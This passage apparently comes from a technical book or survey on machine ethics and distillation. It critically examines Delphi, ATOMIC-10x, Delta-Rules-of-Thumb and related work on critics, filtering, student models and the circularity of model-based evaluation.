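An experiment with smaller amounts of training data suggests that pretraining contributed a great deal. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on 0.1% of the training items, about 1,400 of them, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set. Always choosing the most common class would score 66% on free-form items and 50% on yes/no items. The 1,400 examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch how people judge everything from lawnmowing to infidelity. They more likely taught it to express, in the required format, moral tendencies it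 already had. This fits a later finding by Alizadeh and colleagues that pretrained models can label moral situations well without human labels.

The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Training on a random 1% of the data, which included actions in context such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy. Training on a set seven times larger, with only bare actions such as "speaking", gave 87.1%. Writing about actions in context will therefore probably influence a model like Delphi more than a long list of simple rules.

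The Norm Bank's contents explain some general features of Delphi. For example, since most entries come from American crowd workers, a reader can predict that Delphi will do badly on Sri Lankan table manners. But to find out whether particular entries caused a particular verdict, researchers would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the verdict changed. Each attempt would take about three days, so nobody could do this for every doubtful answer.

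### Rawls's procedure

Jiang and colleagues justify learning from examples with the "decision procedure for ethics" that the philosopher John Rawls published in 1951. As they describe it, a philosopher would present many moral situations to many people and look for patterns in their judgements. Personal quirks and biases would tend to drop out because other people wouldn't share them. The philosopher would then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and apply them to new situations. Rawls meant this mainly as a thought experiment, since nobody then could have collected enough judgements.

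The procedure can't remove a prejudice that most people share. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Rawls therefore argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". Principles of justice can overrule common judgements, and firm judgements about cases can show that a principle needs changing. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for this method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit each other.

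The researchers started with cases for two reasons. They thought AI of the time could not apply abstract principles to complicated situations, especially when principles conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also didn't think scientists should decide which moral principles a machine follows. Learning from many people's judgements reduces scientists' influence but doesn't remove it. The researchers still chose the datasets, added Social Bias Frames to promote equality, and later picked the queries for Delphi+.

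A more serious difficulty is that Delphi leaves out the step of Rawls's procedure that would have made it interpretable. That step produces explications, which are written principles that a person can read, test against counterexamples and improve. Delphi extracts patterns from people's judgements and applies them to new situations, but the patterns exist only in its parameters. Reflective equilibrium requires adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other, and Delphi has no written principles to adjust. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi doesn't complete the process and offer it as a foundation for systems that might, including their own Delphi-Hybrid, which adds written moral rules.

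### Did a survey become a judge?

Delphi's developers say it is descriptive: it predicts what people would judge and doesn't tell anyone what is right. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reply that a model which produces moral judgements can't avoid being normative, because to call something wrong is to say how people ought to act. They accept that the Norm Bank might be useful for describing people's views. But a psychologist with such data would report how different groups answered, whereas Delphi outputs a verdict, such as "it's wrong", on a situation nobody was asked about.

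Talat and colleagues also object to the way Delphi combines opinions. They consider it a category error to treat moral judgments like a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, whose average is often close to the truth because the ox has a definite weight that somebody can check. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas most people share it, but that doesn't make it right. Many Americans once accepted slavery, and public argument helped change such views. A model that learns from the opinions of one period gives no one a chance to argue back, and Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy".

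They also raise a problem about responsibility. A crowd worker who writes that something is rude can be asked to defend the claim. Delphi recombines thousands of such claims into verdicts that no worker gave and that some would reject, so nobody can be asked to defend them. Some of its verdicts aren't moral ones. For example, Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is sound medical advice, but ignoring it isn't immoral.

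Jiang and colleagues responded in an expanded version of their preprint. They compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They argue that Delphi's answers can also be read as reports of opinion, and that showing anyone should follow them would take a further argument. They say that people should not use Delphi for moral advice. They also defend averaging moral judgements, without taking a position on whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, combining many judgements might bring us closer to them, as averaging guesses helps estimate the number of marbles in a jar, and if they don't, the result still describes what many people believe.

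Jiang and colleagues also respond to Talat and colleagues' charge that a collection of conflicting judgements can't support a consistent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues have the better argument here, because moral philosophers routinely start from intuitions that contradict one another and try to work towards principles that don't. The charge would be right only if the contradictions had to remain at the end. However, Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way philosophers have in mind.

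The comparison with a survey is less convincing. The World Values Survey reports what share of people in a country gave each answer, so readers can see who holds a view and how many disagree. Delphi answers only "it's rude". An answer such as "most of the American workers in our data would probably call this rude" would have been much easier to read as a description of people's views, and would have warned users in Colombo or Delhi that it might not reflect their own norms.

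The researchers' own applications are even harder to reconcile with a purely descriptive aim. In one experiment, a language model proposed five possible next sentences for a story, and the system used Delphi's scores to choose among them, favoring the most morally acceptable. Readers rated the finished stories as more caring and fair than those from other methods. But the system used the scores as a standard the story had to meet, with no person there to interpret them as a report about public opinion. Talat and colleagues were right about this kind of use, whatever one thinks of the public demo.

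### Merging moral datasets in 2026

Delphi's training labels at least derive from people's judgements. A model also supplied many of the labels in a more recent collection, *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026), which merges ETHICS and Social Chemistry with UniMoral, a dataset about how people reach moral decisions. Its 421,662 samples are intended for instruction tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns from example requests and answers.

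ETHICS and UniMoral label actions by ethical approach, such as deontology, which judges acts by duties, or utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being. Social Chemistry instead records moral foundations such as care and loyalty. Zeng and Mai wanted both kinds of label on every scenario, so they trained two classifiers to predict the missing labels. The ethical-approach classifier did well on existing labels, with an overall F1 of 0.91, but scored only 0.79 for common-sense morality. The moral-foundation classifier gave ratings from 0 to 4. It matched the recorded rating only 54% of the time but was within one step 96% of the time.

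As a result, Social Chemistry's rule about noisy blenders could now carry a utilitarian verdict predicted by a classifier rather than given by a person. The dataset records where each scenario came from, so a careful reader can work out that the classifier produced any such verdict on a Social Chemistry rule, but anyone who takes the labels at face value will mistake a model's guess for a person's judgement. Zeng and Mai acknowledge that these predictions may introduce errors.

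They then used GPT-5.2 to write templates that turn the samples into requests and answers, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on different mixtures of moral and general data. The moral data did not harm the model's general abilities. The fine-tuned models all scored between 70.8 and 71.2 on a standard set of tests, up from 68.5 before fine-tuning.

The moral benefits are much less clear. Zeng and Mai tested whether a model that agrees with a value also chooses the action that fits it. The score was 0.8485 with no moral data, 0.8521 when moral data made up 10% of the mixture, and 0.8378 at 70%. With one training run per mixture, the small gain at 10% could easily be chance, and Zeng and Mai call their results preliminary. The test also measures only consistency. A model that rejected honesty and then chose to lie would pass, so even a large improvement wouldn't show that the model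 had learned the judgements in the dataset.

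## ATOMIC-10x: a language model writes a commonsense knowledge base

Delphi learned from people's judgements, but paying people to write limits how large a repository can grow. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used a language model instead. GPT-3 produced 6.5 million statements about everyday causes and effects, such as what somebody probably wants after an argument. A second model, trained on human ratings, removed the doubtful ones, and a small third model learned from the rest. The statements aren't moral norms, but Choi's group later adapted the method to moral judgements and values in Delta-Rules-of-Thumb and in ValuePrism, the dataset behind Kaleido.

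ATOMIC-10x started from ATOMIC, a collection of common sense written by crowd workers. The original ATOMIC had 877,000 short descriptions, linked to everyday events by nine if-then relations, according to *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026). Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues expanded it to about 1.3 million entries and 23 relations in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*. Each entry has three parts: an event ("X pays Y a compliment"), a relation (X's intention) and an inference ("to be nice"). COMET models are trained on ATOMIC to write inferences about new events. West and colleagues called their machine-written version ATOMIC-10x because it has about ten times as many entries as ATOMIC 2020 for the relations it covers.

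### From matching probabilities to sampling text

The earliest form of distillation, from 2006, trained a small model on synthetic data that a large model had produced. As *KDFP* (2026) recounts, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues instead trained the student to match all of the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose a teacher looks at a photo and gives "dog" 70%, "wolf" 25% and "cat" 5%. A plain label of "dog" would hide the fact that a wolf was a near miss, while the three probabilities preserve it. Training minimises the cross-entropy between teacher and student:

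$$H(T, S) = -\sum_{y} T(y)\,\log S(y)$$

$T(y)$ is the probability the teacher gives to answer $y$, and $S(y)$ is the student's. The sum runs over all possible answers, so it has three terms for the photo. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

For a language model, every possible string of text is an answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten pieces, so no computer can add up a term for each one. One earlier solution kept only the teacher's most likely string.

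West and colleagues started from the fact that the sum is a weighted average. Each string contributes $-\log S(y)$, weighted by how often the teacher would produce it. Anyone can estimate such an average by drawing samples, just as a pollster estimates a national average without asking the whole country:

$$H(T, S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\left[-\log S(y)\right] \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log S(y_i)$$

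The teacher generates the strings $y_1$ to $y_N$. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss for training a language model on text, so distillation amounts to generating a lot of text with the teacher and training the student on it. This doesn't require the teacher's full set of probabilities, which was unavailable for GPT-3.

Because the samples are separate pieces of text, the researchers could also choose which ones to pass on. They called GPT-3 with a suitable prompt $p$ the "loose teacher", $L$, and multiplied its probabilities by the verdict of a critic, $A(x)$, which is 1 for an acceptable text $x$ and 0 for any other:

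$$T(x) \propto L(x \mid p) \cdot A(x)$$

Suppose the loose teacher produces three inferences with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the critic rejects the second. Its probability becomes zero, and the other two scale up to 71% and 29%. In practice, the researchers simply deleted the entries that the critic rejected.

The derivation is exact only for plain sampling. West and colleagues excluded GPT-3's least likely words at each step and removed duplicate entries afterwards, so the student's training data differed from the teacher's distribution even before the critic was applied.

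### How GPT-3 wrote the entries

GPT-3 first generated events. The researchers picked 100 good events from ATOMIC 2020, put ten randomly chosen ones into a numbered list ("X looks at flowers", "X does not learn from Y"), and had the model continue the list. They repeated this with different selections and got 165,000 distinct events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written data.

The model then wrote inferences for each event under seven relations, all concerning causes and effects.

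| Relation | What GPT-3 had to supply | Event | Inference in ATOMIC-10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAttr | How others see X | X takes care of a monkey | kind |
| xReact | How X feels | X is not well liked | lonely |
| xEffect | What happens to X or what X does next | X steals his grandfather's sword | is punished by his grandfather |
| xIntent | Why X does it | X takes up new employment | to be self sufficient |
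| xWant | What X wants afterwards | X and Y engage in an argument | to avoid Y |
| xNeed | What X needed beforehand | X learns to type fast | to have taken typing lessons |
| HinderedBy | What could prevent it | X sings a song | X can't remember the lyrics |

The prompts phrased each relation as an unfinished sentence. For xNeed, the prompt gave GPT-3 ten examples such as "Before Jamie gets a date, Jamie has to ask someone out", followed by a new event and the words "Alex has". The researchers used ordinary names in the prompts because these worked better than "X" and "Y", then restored the letters afterwards.

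Generating ten inferences for each pairing of event and relation produced about 11.6 million. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million. West and colleagues estimate that these cost about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent each. They put the cost of the 609,000 comparable human-written entries at $40,000, or about six cents each.

To keep the cost down, the researchers used two versions of GPT-3. The largest, Davinci (175 billion parameters), wrote only the events, and a smaller one, Curie, wrote the inferences. OpenAI hadn't published Curie's size, but EleutherAI, a research group, estimated it at about 6.7 billion parameters by comparing benchmark scores.

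Three crowd workers then rated each entry in samples from both collections. An entry was accepted if most of them thought it was at least sometimes true. The workers accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's entries and 86.8% of the human-written ones. Their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect), and "sometimes true" is a lenient standard. The entry about the sword thief's grandfather punishing him could be accepted even if most thieves' grandfathers wouldn't punish them.

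The larger collection was also more varied overall, though not for every relation. GPT-3's million entries about feelings contain only about 2,000 distinct answers, while the 62,000 entries written by people contain 12,000. The prompt may be partly responsible, since its examples were mostly single words such as "loved" and "excited". GPT-3's answers averaged 1.8 words, compared with 4.0 for people's.

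### The critic

The critic was a large version of RoBERTa that the researchers had first trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. Workers rated 10,000 randomly chosen entries, this time with one worker per entry. The researchers used 8,000 of these ratings for training and the rest for tuning and testing. People therefore had to judge only a small sample, which is much quicker than writing a whole knowledge base.

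Some of the entries the critic removed described odd events, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath." Others paired a sensible event with an inference that contradicts it. In one, X can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. To check that the critic could detect contradictions as well as odd phrasing, West and colleagues measured how well different versions ranked acceptable entries above unacceptable ones. A random ranking scored 79.3. A critic given only the inference scored 81.9, and one given only the event scored 86.2. Combining these two assessments gave 87.1, while the full critic, which could compare the event with the inference, scored 94.0.

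The critic is a neural network that gives no reasons for its rejections, so readers can inspect the entries that remain but can't learn why others were removed. It also learned only what its raters found plausible. This hardly matters for the shirt, but on a subject where people disagree, such a critic could delete a minority's view because the raters didn't share it.

### What it takes to reach 96.4%

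The critic gives each entry a confidence score, and the researchers can choose the cutoff. West and colleagues had people rate the results at several cutoffs. Multiplying each collection's size by its acceptance rate gives a rough count of its good entries, and subtracting that from the total gives a rough count of the bad ones.

| Collection | Entries | Accepted by raters | Acceptable entries | Other entries |
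|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Mild filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million | 0.6 million |
| Moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million | 0.4 million |
| Strict filter | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million | 0.14 million |
| Strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million | 0.09 million |
| ATOMIC 2020, same relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million | 0.08 million |

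Reaching 96.4% meant discarding 4 million entries, of which about 2.7 million were acceptable, more than half of all the acceptable entries. The mild filter was much more efficient. It removed roughly 0.8 million bad entries and 0.6 million acceptable ones, which was enough to raise the share of acceptable entries above that of the human-written collection. In the last step, from 3.0 to 2.5 million entries, about nine in ten of the deleted entries were acceptable.

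This waste was affordable because the entries were cheap. The $6,000 estimate may leave out the ratings for the critic, which at 17 cents per task would add at most $1,700. Even with that added, each acceptable entry in the strictest version cost about a third of a cent, compared with between seven and eight cents for an equivalent human-written entry.

To test whether such a cautious filter kept only bland, repetitive entries, the researchers removed entries until no two inferences for the same event and relation shared much wording. This left 68% of the unfiltered collection and 80% of the most strictly filtered version, so filtering made the collection proportionally less repetitive. But it also more than halved the number of distinct entries, from 4.4 to 2.0 million. Because the test compares only wording, it can't show whether the critic removed unusual but true observations, which raters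 may be slower to accept.

The comparison with human authors is also a little unfair, because it sets GPT-3's best entries against all of the workers'. In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues trained a separate critic for each source. Keeping the best 40% brought both the human-written entries and those from Curie to 91.7%. Curie did better under stricter filters, with 98.3% against 90% for the human entries when only the best 20% remained, but those figures rest on about 60 entries each. Much of the machine's advantage therefore came from generating more entries than needed and keeping the best. Two weaker models that researchers could run on their own computers, GPT-J and T5-11B, also rose from 72% and 65% to 88 or 89% at the 40% cutoff.

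### Why the student beat its teacher

The student was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. West and colleagues trained it on the entries in a single pass, then tested several models on 1,000 event-relation pairs, using human-written events that the student hadn't seen.

| Model | Inferences accepted by raters |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without training on ATOMIC | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
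| COMET trained on human-written ATOMIC 2020 | 81.5% |
| COMET trained on unfiltered ATOMIC-10x | 78.4% |
| COMET trained on the moderately filtered version | 82.9% |
| COMET trained on the strictest version | 87.5% |

These results are from 2021, and today's general models are far more capable than GPT-3. West and colleagues describe the student as a hundred times smaller than its teacher, which is true if the teacher is Davinci. But they tested GPT-3 with the same method they had used to build the collection, in which Curie wrote the inferences. If EleutherAI's estimate of Curie's size is right, the student was between four and five times smaller than the model it beat.

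The best student scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-3. About nine of those points come from the critic, since the student trained on unfiltered entries scored 78.4%. The ratings gave the best student information about GPT-3's mistakes that GPT-3 didn't have. A fairer comparison would have been with GPT-3 plus the critic. West and colleagues left that combination out because the critic sometimes rejects every inference GPT-3 generates for an event, leaving no answer to rate.

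The other five points are more puzzling, because the student was trained only on GPT-3's unfiltered output. West and colleagues suggest that training may have filtered out some errors or that the student may have benefited from specialising in one subject, but they didn't test either idea. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also notes that a student can surpass a teacher with the same architecture.

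Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a mathematical account of how training might filter out errors. They imagine an expert that picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. With ten possible answers, one of them right, and ρ = 0.4, the right answer comes up 64% of the time (60% deliberately and 4% by luck) and each wrong answer 4% of the time. A student that reproduces these probabilities perfectly is also right 64% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues prove that pure imitation can never beat the best of its sources in their setting. But a student that always gives its most probable answer is right every time, because the errors are spread over nine wrong answers and none of them is as probable as the right one.

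They confirmed the effect in chess. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its training games. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model learned from 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

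This probably accounts for only some of the five points, because West and colleagues removed duplicates. An inference that GPT-3 gave eight times for the same event therefore counted once, the same as an error it made once. The student model could still pool evidence across similar events, since people who miss a bus, a train or a flight mostly feel the same way.

Averaging also can't remove an error that the teacher makes consistently. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may repeat them. If GPT-3 usually described poor people as lazy, a student would learn that description more reliably than GPT-3's random errors. Only the critic could remove it, and only if the raters had objected to it. The raters' instructions asked them to flag prejudice and gave the claim that homeless people are lazy as an example, but the critic was trained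 on their ratings of truth, which were separate from the flags.

### What the text reveals about GPT-3

West and colleagues say that knowledge distilled as text can be "understood and evaluated", and this is true of each entry. A reader can see that GPT-3 associates an argument with wanting to avoid the other person, and can disagree. But the entry records only one output under one prompt, so it doesn't show how GPT-3 arrived at the inference or whether the same association affects its other answers.

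A missing entry is even harder to interpret. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models encode facts that they don't express. They asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' internal states. The classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than scores based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. ATOMIC-10x contains at most ten attempts per event and relation, so a gap in the collection doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge. The *Inside-Out* figures don't transfer directly,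 however, because the questions in ATOMIC-10x have many good answers.

The critic makes the text better for teaching a student model but a worse record of what GPT-3 believes, because it tries to delete the false beliefs that someone auditing GPT-3 would particularly want to see. A more recent project, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), keeps false beliefs. It had GPT-4.1 write out 100 million factual statements for $14,000, about a seventh of the price per entry of ATOMIC-10x. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that the collection was significantly less accurate than earlier benchmarks had indicated, with many inconsistencies and invented facts. Filtering would have made these problems much harder to find. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building such collections from any model, also deliberately includes false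 beliefs. It describes the result as a "lower bound" on what the model holds, since the wording of the prompt affects the output.

The student, COMET, isn't readable either, because it is a neural network like its teacher. Acharya, Velasquez and Song (2024) write in *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* that a student guided by symbolic representations offers insight into its decisions, whereas an ordinary student remains a black box. That could be true of a decision tree or a set of logical rules, which they also discuss, but every student in their table of 20 projects is a neural network. As with Delphi, correcting an entry doesn't change the model until someone retrains it, though retraining COMET takes much less compute.

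### Text as the usual route for distillation

Developers now commonly train language models on text written by larger ones. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls this the "more common and realistic way" to distil a language model, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers routinely train open models on the outputs of closed ones. In most of this work, developers use the text to train a capable student model and don't intend to publish it as a reference that people can correct.

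The method has also spread well beyond common sense. Acharya and colleagues classify 18 of the 20 projects they cover as direct distillation, in which a student model trains on what a teacher model writes, as with ATOMIC-10x. In a multilevel version, each student becomes the teacher for the next round, with filtering between rounds. A third version uses reinforcement learning. A model generates answers, a scoring model trained on human preferences picks the best, and the first model trains on those before generating more. Choi's group later built *NovaCOMET*, which replaces ATOMIC's fixed list of relations with open-ended ones.

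Much of the text that teacher models have generated in recent work is worked reasoning. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) groups ATOMIC-10x with this work as "symbolic distillation" and argues that such methods often record only one line of reasoning per question, which captures too little of what the teacher can do. This objection applies more to later work than to ATOMIC-10x, which has ten inferences for each event and relation.

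For reasoning tasks, developers can often replace the critic with a check against a known answer, a strategy that *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) includes in its benchmark. Filtering helps in some cases but not others. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, a student trained on the 6,000 teacher attempts that passed every test scored 33.4, compared with 28.2 for one trained on all 10,000. But *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that students did better when trained on all of the teacher's answers than on only the correct ones. A wrong answer may still contain useful steps, and a strict filter leaves less variety to learn from. Developers who distil moral judgements face the same trade-off, but they have no answer key, so their critic can only learn which judgements its raters accept.

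## Delta-Rules-of-Thumb: distilling the contexts that change a moral judgement

Setting a fire is usually dangerous, but it is fine at a barbecue and much worse if done for revenge. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method behind ATOMIC-10x to collect such contexts. Its dataset, Delta-Rules-of-Thumb, takes 115,000 everyday actions from Social Chemistry and lists contexts that make each one more or less acceptable, with a reason for each context. Crowd workers wrote the actions, and language models wrote the contexts and reasons.

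### Defeasible judgements

A conclusion is defeasible if new information could overturn it, as is the case for many of those in NormBank. If Tweety is a bird, Tweety probably flies, unless Tweety is a penguin. A judgement can change more than once. A campfire is fine, a campfire in a field of dry grass isn't, and a fire in dry grass may be fine if firefighters are burning it off on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock held that a conclusion is warranted if the argument for it ends up undefeated given all of one's evidence.

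Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues had already collected such details from people in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). They asked crowd workers for one detail that supports each of about 10,000 Social Chemistry norms ("especially if...") and one that undermines it ("unless..."). For example, "It is good to respect your parents" is less convincing if the parents are abusive. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a model that instead generates a question about the missing detail. If someone offers a cup of coffee, a useful question is "Who did you offer it to?", because offering coffee to a colleague is kind, but offering it to a toddler is irresponsible.

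In Rudinger and colleagues' data, a detail strengthens or weakens a norm, whereas in Delta-Rules-of-Thumb it makes an action more or less acceptable. The two effects can be opposite. For example, a good excuse weakens the norm "it's rude to flake out on someone" but makes flaking out more acceptable.

### How the student wrote its own training data

GPT-3 generated every entry in ATOMIC-10x. To save on fees, Rao and colleagues used GPT-3 only for the first batch of data, then trained the student model on further data it had generated itself. They call this iterative self-distillation.

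1. GPT-3 received 60,000 actions. For each, the prompt asked for situations that make the action more ethical or more unethical, with an explanation. This produced 212,000 contexts and rationales.
2. A critic filtered out contexts that seemed not to have the requested effect, which left 85,000 examples.
3. The researchers trained Flan-T5, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, on these examples. This was the first student.
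4. The first student wrote ten contexts in each direction for a new set of actions. The critic and a filter against repetition left 434,000, and the researchers trained the student further on them.
5. The improved student did the same for more actions, which gave 466,000 examples for another round of training.
6. The resulting model wrote contexts for 94,000 actions. The researchers pooled these with the earlier data and kept only entries to which the critic gave a score above 0.96, compared with 0.8 in earlier rounds. This left 578,000 contexts, and a final student trained on them.

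The critic was a smaller language model trained on ratings of about 20,000 of GPT-3's contexts, each judged by three workers and labelled by majority vote. It was right on 86% of held-out examples, but good contexts outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in the ratings, so a critic that accepted everything would be right about 75% of the time on a similar mix. The held-out examples also included only contexts on which all three workers agreed, so the 86% figure doesn't show how the critic handles disputed cases.

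### Removing contexts that say the same thing

A model that writes ten contexts for one action will often repeat itself in different words. To catch this, Rao and colleagues used a model that estimates whether one statement entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second is too. They went through the contexts for an action in order and applied this rule:

$$\text{keep } c_i \text{ if, for every earlier kept } c_j:\quad P(c_i \to c_j) < 0.5 \ \text{ or } \ P(c_j \to c_i) < 0.5$$

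$P(c_i \to c_j)$ is the estimated probability that context $c_i$ entails context $c_j$. The rule drops a context only if it and an earlier kept context entail each other. Suppose the student proposes three contexts that make setting a fire less acceptable, with invented probabilities:

| Context | Entails context 1 | Context 1 entails it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a field of dry grass | – | – | Kept, since nothing came before it |
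| 2. In a dry, grassy field | 0.95 | 0.93 | Dropped |
| 3. In a field of dry grass on a windy day | 0.98 | 0.10 | Kept |

Context 3 entails context 1, but context 1 doesn't entail context 3, because a field of dry grass needn't be windy. The wind is a further reason not to light the fire, and a rule that dropped contexts for one-way entailment would lose it. The rule doesn't compare context 3 with context 2, which it has already removed.

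The researchers tested each part of the process by retraining without it. Without the entailment filter, the second-round student had more training data but wrote an average of 4.73 valid, distinct contexts in ten attempts, compared with 5.21 with the filter. Training it on only the most probable context for each action and direction lowered the figure to 2.16. The filter didn't make the student's top answer more accurate, though. People accepted 62% of its top contexts with the filter and 63% without it.

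### What the entries look like

Of the 578,000 contexts, 266,000 make an action more acceptable and 312,000 make it less acceptable. Each context has its own rationale. These published examples are slightly condensed.

| Action | Context | Effect | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting your mom borrow your car | She can't afford one and has a job interview | More acceptable | It shows kindness and generosity |
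| Letting your mom borrow your car | She is under the influence of drugs or alcohol | Less acceptable | It could put other people in danger |
| Not wanting to be friends with an ex | You have children together | Less acceptable | It will be harder to raise them together |
| Flaking out on someone | They have been harming themselves or someone else | More acceptable | It is self-preservation and prioritises the person's safety |

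People who checked a sample of 1,000 entries judged 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the rationales valid. If the sample is representative, about 81,000 of the contexts are invalid. Rudinger and colleagues found that details people wrote for social norms were valid about as often as these contexts. Their checkers confirmed 90.1% of the details meant to strengthen a norm and 84.6% of those meant to weaken one. The two groups of checkers answered slightly different questions, so the small difference between the datasets means little.

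The contexts were also harder to judge than the rationales. All three raters agreed on 57% of the contexts but more than 90% of the rationales. Rao and colleagues expected this because moral judgements are subjective, and they settled disagreements by vote.

Some of the final student's mistakes are obvious. For staying up all night, it generated the irrelevant context "while in a relationship". When prompted for a context that makes offering people money less acceptable, it gave one where the recipient is in financial difficulty, which most people would think makes the offer better. Other outputs suggest bias. When Rao and colleagues prompted the student for contexts that make a lack of free speech in various countries less acceptable, it generated a workplace for the United States, Britain and Japan, but a history of human rights abuses for Thailand, Korea and Russia. The researchers suspect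 that it inherited a Western bias from GPT-3.

The prompts cause another problem because they always require a context. Rudinger and colleagues let their workers answer that nothing would change a norm, but GPT-3 did not have that option. It would probably have supplied a context even when asked what would make an indefensible act more ethical. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no context justifies an act like genocide, but they set such cases aside because Social Chemistry mostly concerns everyday life.

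Readers must accept a research-only agreement to get the data. Retraining the student model on a corrected version would take about 28 hours on eight graphics cards, which many university groups could manage.

### Did the student beat GPT-4?

Rao and colleagues report that their final student outperformed GPT-4, with the critic rating 86% of the student's top contexts valid compared with 77% of GPT-4's. But the same critic had chosen the student's training data, so the student had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples of what the critic accepts, while GPT-4 had only a short prompt. Human ratings, where the researchers collected them, are much less favorable to the students.

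| Model | Valid according to the critic | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53% | 56% |
| First student | 68% | 54% |
| Student after one round of self-distillation | 75% | 60% |
| Student after two rounds | 79% | 62% |
| Final student | 86% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | Not rated |

The critic accepted slightly fewer of GPT-3's outputs than people did, but 14 to 17 percentage points more of the students' outputs. The first student's acceptance rate was 15 points higher than GPT-3's when judged by the critic, but slightly lower when judged by people. On the same actions, the critic accepted 79% of outputs after two rounds of self-distillation and 75% after one, while people accepted 62% in both cases.

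The final student did improve on its teacher, but by 15 points when people judged the contexts, compared with 33 when the critic did. We don't know whether it beat GPT-4. If people had agreed with the critic about GPT-4 as closely as they did about GPT-3, they would have accepted nearly 80% of GPT-4's contexts, well above the student's 71%. That is a guess based on one other model, but it casts doubt on the claim that the student beat GPT-4. The comparison also doesn't cover today's models, which are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023.

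Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Rao and colleagues also trained a student on GPT-3's contexts without using the critic. The critic accepted 60% of that student's contexts and people accepted 51%, a gap of nine points even without filtering. The critic may give higher scores to the typical, fluent contexts that a trained student produces as its first choice.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Preference Leakage*. They trained each student on text from one of three large models, then had the large models judge the students. In most pairings, each judge favoured the student trained on its own text. The bias was greatest for the smallest students and particularly strong on subjective questions. Unlike these judges, the critic in Rao and colleagues' work selected the training text instead of writing it, but it also judged a small student on a subjective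 matter.

Search engines offer a closer parallel. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call it circularity when the same model helps to produce results and then grades them. They used a judging model to reorder the results of existing search systems. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 according to that model, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to people. The reordering had still improved the results by human standards. A critic can therefore be useful for filtering results but unreliable for grading them afterwards. The remedy is to have people who had no part in the filtering grade every system in the comparison.

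Repeated filtering could also change what the student learns. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models retrained repeatedly on their own filtered output. Suppose a model estimates a quantity as 7, the true value is 10, and the filter favours answers near 11. Retraining first improves the estimate by moving it towards 10, then moves it past 10 to 11. Yi and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, estimates converge to the value the filter favours, and they found similar patterns in experiments with small neural networks. A stricter filter changes how fast the estimates converge, but not the value they reach.

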